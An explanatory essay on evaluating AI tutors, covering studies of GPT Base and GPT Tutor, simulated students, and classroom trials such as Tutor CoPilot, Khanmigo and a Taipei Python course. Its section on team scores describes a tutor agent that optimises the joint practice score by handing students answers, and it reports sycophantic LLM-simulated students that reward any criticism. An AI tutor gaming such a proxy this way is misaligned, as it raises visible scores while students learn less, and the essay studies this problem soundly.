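GPT Base raised practice scores by 48% but lowered exam scores by 17%. GPT Tutor raised practice scores by 127% but made no detectable difference to exam scores, and the margin of error allows a gain of at most about two percentage points. Anyone who judged by practice scores would have chosen GPT Base over a textbook, even though students with a textbook did better on the exam.

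GPT Base was right only about half the time when the researchers asked it for the answer to each practice problem ten times, but its mistakes don't seem to be the main cause of the harm. On problems where it made more logical errors, students did much worse in practice but not clearly worse on the matching exam problem. Bastani and colleagues think students relied on GPT Base to solve the problems for them, and the message students sent most often was "What is the answer?"

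Students who used GPT Base didn't realize they had learned less, and those who used GPT Tutor thought they had done better on the exam when they hadn't. Asking people to rate their partner, as researchers did in Overcooked and Hanabi, would not have revealed the harm. The exam came at the end of the same session, so the results don't show how long the difference lasted.

### Why the team score rewards the wrong behaviour

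In Overcooked, nothing after the last timestep counts. For a tutor, almost everything that matters comes later, when the student works alone.

Suppose a student and an agent work on ten practice problems together. If the agent supplies the answers, the pair gets all ten right, but the student can then solve only one kind of problem alone in the exam. If the agent only gives hints, the pair gets six right and the student can solve four kinds. An agent trained on the pair's score will supply the answers, even though the student learns less that way.

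The same behaviour would be good teamwork in a kitchen, where a helpful agent fetches the dishes if a person is slow at it. But if a tutor takes over whatever a student is bad at, the student doesn't get better at it. In Cramped Room, a person could do an idle agent's share of the work without any effect on the score. GPT Base did the work for the student, and the practice score again didn't show who had done it.

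The obvious remedy is to reward the tutor for what the student can do later. In the notation used for adaptive partners, the tutor should maximise the expected score of the student's final policy, π_H,K, playing alone:

V(π_A) = E[score of π_H,K without the agent]

An exam result is much harder to train on than a game score. It may come months later, and it combines the effects of hundreds of the tutor's decisions with whatever the student learned from teachers and friends. An agent can't practise on a million real students who each take a five-month course, so researchers have usually trained tutors on simulated students.

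### Simulated students before Overcooked

Researchers have used simulated students to plan lessons since the 1960s. They record how real students answer, fit a model of how each activity changes what a student knows, and then search for the order of activities that leaves the simulated student knowing the most.

In a common model called Bayesian knowledge tracing, a student either has or hasn't learned a skill, and the tutor uses their answers to estimate which. Suppose a tutor thinks there is a 40% chance that a student can add fractions. Students who have learned the skill answer correctly 90% of the time, and the others guess correctly 20% of the time. After one correct answer, the probability rises to 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.12), or 75%. If each exercise also gives a student who hasn't learned the skill a 10% chance of learning it, the probability becomes 77.5%. Three correct answers in a row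 take it past 95%, a common threshold for moving on.

This model leaves out forgetting, so a tutor that plans with it has no reason to return to fractions a month later, even if a review would help. The same omission mattered in experiments on vocabulary and other flashcard-style learning. Policies computed from a student model beat the alternatives in 11 of 14 such experiments. In two of the other three, the researchers found no difference, and the student model left out forgetting.

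Doroudi, Aleven and Brunskill's student model predicted that an adaptive policy for a fractions tutor would beat an ordinary one, but real students learned about as much with either. *Robust Evaluation Matrix* (2017) proposes testing each policy in simulation under several student models before trying it on students. The results form a grid, with a row for each policy and a column for each model. If a policy does best under only one model, its advantage probably depends on that model's assumptions.

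The grid is a sensible precaution, but it failed in the researchers' next experiment. Several models predicted that a simple policy would beat the baseline, but real students again showed no significant difference. The researchers later found that the students were quite different from those in the earlier data and that the problems came in a different order, both likely reasons for the result. Models fitted to the same records can all be wrong together, much as two clones of Overcooked players can get stuck in the same places.

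The three researchers also went through the controlled experiments, up to the end of 2018, that compared a policy learned from data with another way of ordering instruction. They found about 40:

| Result with real students | Experiments |
|---|---|
| Learned policy beat every alternative | 21 |
| Learned policy helped only weaker students | 4 |
| Learned policy beat some alternatives but not others | 4 |
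| No significant difference | 10 |
| An alternative won | 1 |

This looks like a good result for simulated students, but many of the benefits were measured against weak alternatives. About 70% of the experiments that found a benefit compared the learned policy only with a random order or with other policies that nobody had shown to work, compared with 35% of the experiments that found no benefit. In classrooms, where students also learn from other sources, only three of 15 experiments found a clear advantage, and another four found one for weaker students. When the topics built on each other, as they do in most of school mathematics, no experiment found that a learned policy beat every alternative. At least 23 other papers tested their policies only on simulated students.

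Education researchers had run into the trouble with human proxies before Carroll and colleagues recorded people playing Overcooked. They had also learned that simulated students were most useful for narrow tasks, such as memorising word pairs, where psychologists already had good models of learning and the students were new to the material.

### Students played by language models

Older models of students produced only right and wrong answers. Language models can also produce explanations of their reasoning and requests for help, so developers now use them as simulated students to train and test tutors. Simulating a student this way is difficult because the model can usually produce the right answer.

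*Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (2026) tested whether simulated students hold on to a misconception. For example, a student might add fractions by adding the tops and the bottoms, so that 1/2 + 1/3 comes to 2/5. Explaining why the pieces must be the same size should help this student more than correcting a different mistake or just saying that the answer is wrong. The simulated students corrected themselves at similarly high rates after all three kinds of feedback. They seemed to respond to any criticism by dropping the misconception and solving the problem properly.

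A tutor trained on such a simulated student would receive as much reward for saying "wrong" as for finding the misconception. Some improvement after vague feedback would be realistic, since real students also change their answers when told they are wrong and sometimes guess correctly. But these models are poor practice for a tutor because they improve about as much after bad feedback as after good feedback.

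Simulating students' mistakes accurately is also hard. *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models* (2026) argues that because a language model doesn't tie its answers to an explicit record of what the student knows, its errors can look like expert reasoning with a slip added. A real misconception produces the same kind of error repeatedly, which is how a teacher recognises it. The paper also warns that models may reduce varied learners to stereotypes. *Too Smart for Its Own Good?* (2026) uses the term "competence leakage" in its study of simulated young learners, which is based on transcripts of teachers practising with them.

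According to *StudentSim* (2026), earlier research found that simulated students differ systematically from real ones in how often they solve problems and which errors they make. Instructors have also described simulated students as too attentive, too articulate and emotionally flat. *Many Paths to the Same Mistake* (2026) cites evidence that simulators trained on real students' work are substantially better than ones that rely on a written description of the student.

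*StudentSim* trains each simulator on one real learner's records and tests it on other records from the same person. It scores the response to tutoring separately, by checking whether the simulated student gives the right answer after guidance. Separating the two is useful, but a tutor trained to raise the second score has the same problem as GPT Base, because it can easily do so by supplying the answer. According to the paper, only controlled studies with real students can show how closely this score matches what an individual would do after the same guidance.

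Learning rates are probably the hardest thing to reproduce. A real student may solve a problem after a hint on Friday and fail at the same kind of problem on Monday. A language model that plays the student could already use the method before the conversation began, so its improvement during the conversation isn't learning. *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models* notes that convincing language can hide this unrealistic progress.

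Some researchers avoid simulated students. In *Learning to Optimize Feedback for One Million Students*, Schmucker, Pachapurkar and colleagues (2025) used records from a million real students to learn which hint to give after a wrong answer. They compared 43,000 hints and other kinds of help. *Counterfactual learning of new adaptive instructional policies using logged data* (2026) also learns from past records alone. But its evaluation estimates each student's ability from their complete history, which a tutor doesn't have for a new student.

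Another option is to imitate the teacher instead of the student. *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (2026) tested two policies in a classroom study with 104 students. One imitated expert tutoring and the other maximised a reward, and both let students make some of the choices. The imitating policy did better than a baseline that didn't adapt to students, but its lead over the reward-maximising policy was less certain. It was trained with a method that tries to reproduce how often each situation comes up in expert tutoring, rather than with behaviour cloning.

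### Trials with real students

*Tutor CoPilot* (2024) reports the first randomised trial of AI support for live tutoring. The trial tested a tool that suggests replies to a human tutor during a text chat with a student. The tutor stays in charge and can choose among several strategies and edit the wording before sending anything. The trial involved 900 tutors and 1,800 school students, and the researchers randomly chose which tutors got the tool.

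With the tool, 66% of students passed the test on their lesson, compared with 62% without it. *LLM Support for Tutors* reports larger gains for students of the lowest-rated tutors (9 percentage points) and of the least experienced (7 points). End-of-year exam results did not improve significantly, though the trial lasted only two months. The tool cost about $20 per tutor per year, so even a small gain could be worthwhile. The trial also avoided the weakness of a joint score, because it measured the performance of the tutor and the software by what a third person, the student, had learned.

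Students given their own AI tutor may not use it. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports a two-year trial of Khanmigo, the AI tutor on the online learning service Khan Academy, in 18 middle schools in Tennessee. In each school, the researchers randomly chose one or two of the three grades to use Khan Academy with Khanmigo during existing remedial maths sessions. The other grades continued their usual sessions, often with maths software that had no AI tutor. About 2,500 students contributed test scores.

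The program raised maths scores by about 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year. Oreopoulos and Low estimate an effect of 0.14 for students who took part throughout the second year. Both figures are similar to those from other research on Khan Academy practice without AI, so the AI tutor itself may have added little.

The message records suggest that this is because students made little use of Khanmigo. Almost every student tried it at least once, but the median student wrote to it on only a third of the days they practised, and in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. Most messages were very short answers or clicks on a suggested prompt, and only 14.5% contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. Khan Academy made the chat window open automatically in January 2026, but there was no detectable change in how much students used it.

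In Tennessee, the students ignored most of the help that the agent had to offer. An Overcooked study can't reveal this problem, because the participants have agreed to play and the agent is in the kitchen whether they want it or not. In Counter Circuit, it was the agents that ignored help, leaving most of the onions that people put out for them.

Chung, Zhang and colleagues had more success by changing which problems students saw. Their trial, reported in *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, took place in a five-month Python course at ten high schools in Taipei. Every student had the same chatbot, which avoided giving answers until the student had made a substantial effort. Half the students worked through practice problems in a fixed order from easy to hard, while a program chose the difficulty of each problem for the other half.

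The program plans with a simulated student, described by three numbers: how well the student performs at the start, how well they could eventually perform, and how fast they learn. It updates its estimates of these numbers from the student's attempts at each problem and their conversations with the chatbot. Then it simulates many possible sequences of problems, picks the one with the best final result, and gives the student the first problem in that sequence.

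On a written exam without devices, the students with personalised sequences scored 0.15 standard deviations higher than the others (p < .05). The analysis covers 770 of the 1,047 participants, because the researchers excluded students for reasons such as dropping out or suspected cheating. Similar numbers dropped out of both groups.

This is good evidence that planning with a simulated student can help real ones. The model had some advantages that an Overcooked clone lacks. Chung and colleagues had adjusted it using a pilot study on an earlier version of the same platform, and its estimates were corrected as each student worked. The fixed order was also a more reasonable comparison than the random orders in many older experiments.

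The researchers equate the gain with six to nine months of schooling, assuming that students normally improve by 0.2 to 0.3 standard deviations a year. That conversion is hard to justify for a first course in Python, where beginners can improve very quickly. For the same reason, the 0.15 gain isn't directly comparable with the Tennessee results, which come from a general maths test.

Almost all of the benefit went to beginners, who gained 0.215 standard deviations, while students with some experience gained 0.008. If those figures held elsewhere, a school where a fifth of the students were beginners could expect an average gain of about 0.05. The Hechinger Report adds that all the participants were volunteers. They could also earn a certificate that counted towards college applications, so they had more reason to practise than students in a compulsory remedial session.

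Oreopoulos and Low summarise several other trials, most of them shorter. In five British secondary schools, students did at least as well with tutoring messages drafted by an AI and checked by an expert as with messages written by a human tutor. In eleven schools in Ghana, two sessions a week with a maths tutor on WhatsApp raised scores by about 0.36 standard deviations. Physics students at Harvard learned about twice as much from a purpose-built AI tutor as from a well-designed class, as measured by a test straight after the lesson. AI tutors can clearly teach, but the results vary so much that a good result for one tutor in one setting is weak evidence about other tutors or settings.

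### Who decides what counts as help?

These trials judged tutors mainly by test scores, because experiments need a measurable outcome. In a classroom, people want other things too. A student with homework due tomorrow may want to finish it, while the teacher wants to see what the student can't yet do. A parent may care about one child's grade, and the school may care about the average grade.

The choice of goal changes what a tutor learns to do. In 2000, researchers trained a tutoring system to reduce the time students spent on each problem, and it succeeded, but a tutor can do that by choosing quick problems that teach very little. Schmucker and colleagues found trade-offs between policies trained for different goals, even for a decision as small as which hint to show. In Taipei, the personalised sequences would please a school that wanted to help beginners catch up, but would matter little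 to the parents of an experienced student.

Sometimes the conflict is within one person. *College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance* reports that students like AI tools for saving time but also worry about relying on them too much. An assistance game, in which the agent infers a person's goal from their actions, doesn't easily solve this. If a student's most frequent message is "What is the answer?", the agent would naturally infer that they want the answer. To conclude that the student would rather learn the method, the agent needs to assume that people's requests can conflict with their goals and have some idea of when they do.

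Teachers and students may also misjudge how AI tools affect learning. Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's own publication, reports that students who used AI in the Turkish experiment were too optimistic about their learning, while teachers tended to be too worried and to dismiss AI's advantages. If either group set the tutor's reward, the tutor would be trained on that group's mistake.

Teachers are still deciding what help from AI is acceptable, and a request that counts as cheating in one course could be part of the assignment in another. *Could ChatGPT get an engineering degree?* argues that courses that mainly test memorised facts should not allow AI tools in unsupervised work, and should perhaps return to in-person exams. Failing that, it recommends that teachers design unsupervised assignments on the assumption that students will use AI.

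According to *Evidence, trust, and objectivity with generative AI*, policy documents present AI as useful in education but call for stronger norms on disclosing its use, checking its output and who is responsible for it. Students' willingness to use AI tools also depends on what their institution supports and on the norms of their subject, so an AI tutor that fits the norms of a programming course may break those of a history course.

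Records made before a norm changes don't reflect the change, as with the kitchen rule about reaching across another cook's pot. If a teacher decides in January that students must write first drafts of essays without help, an AI tutor trained on the autumn's records will keep offering opening paragraphs until someone tells it about the new rule.
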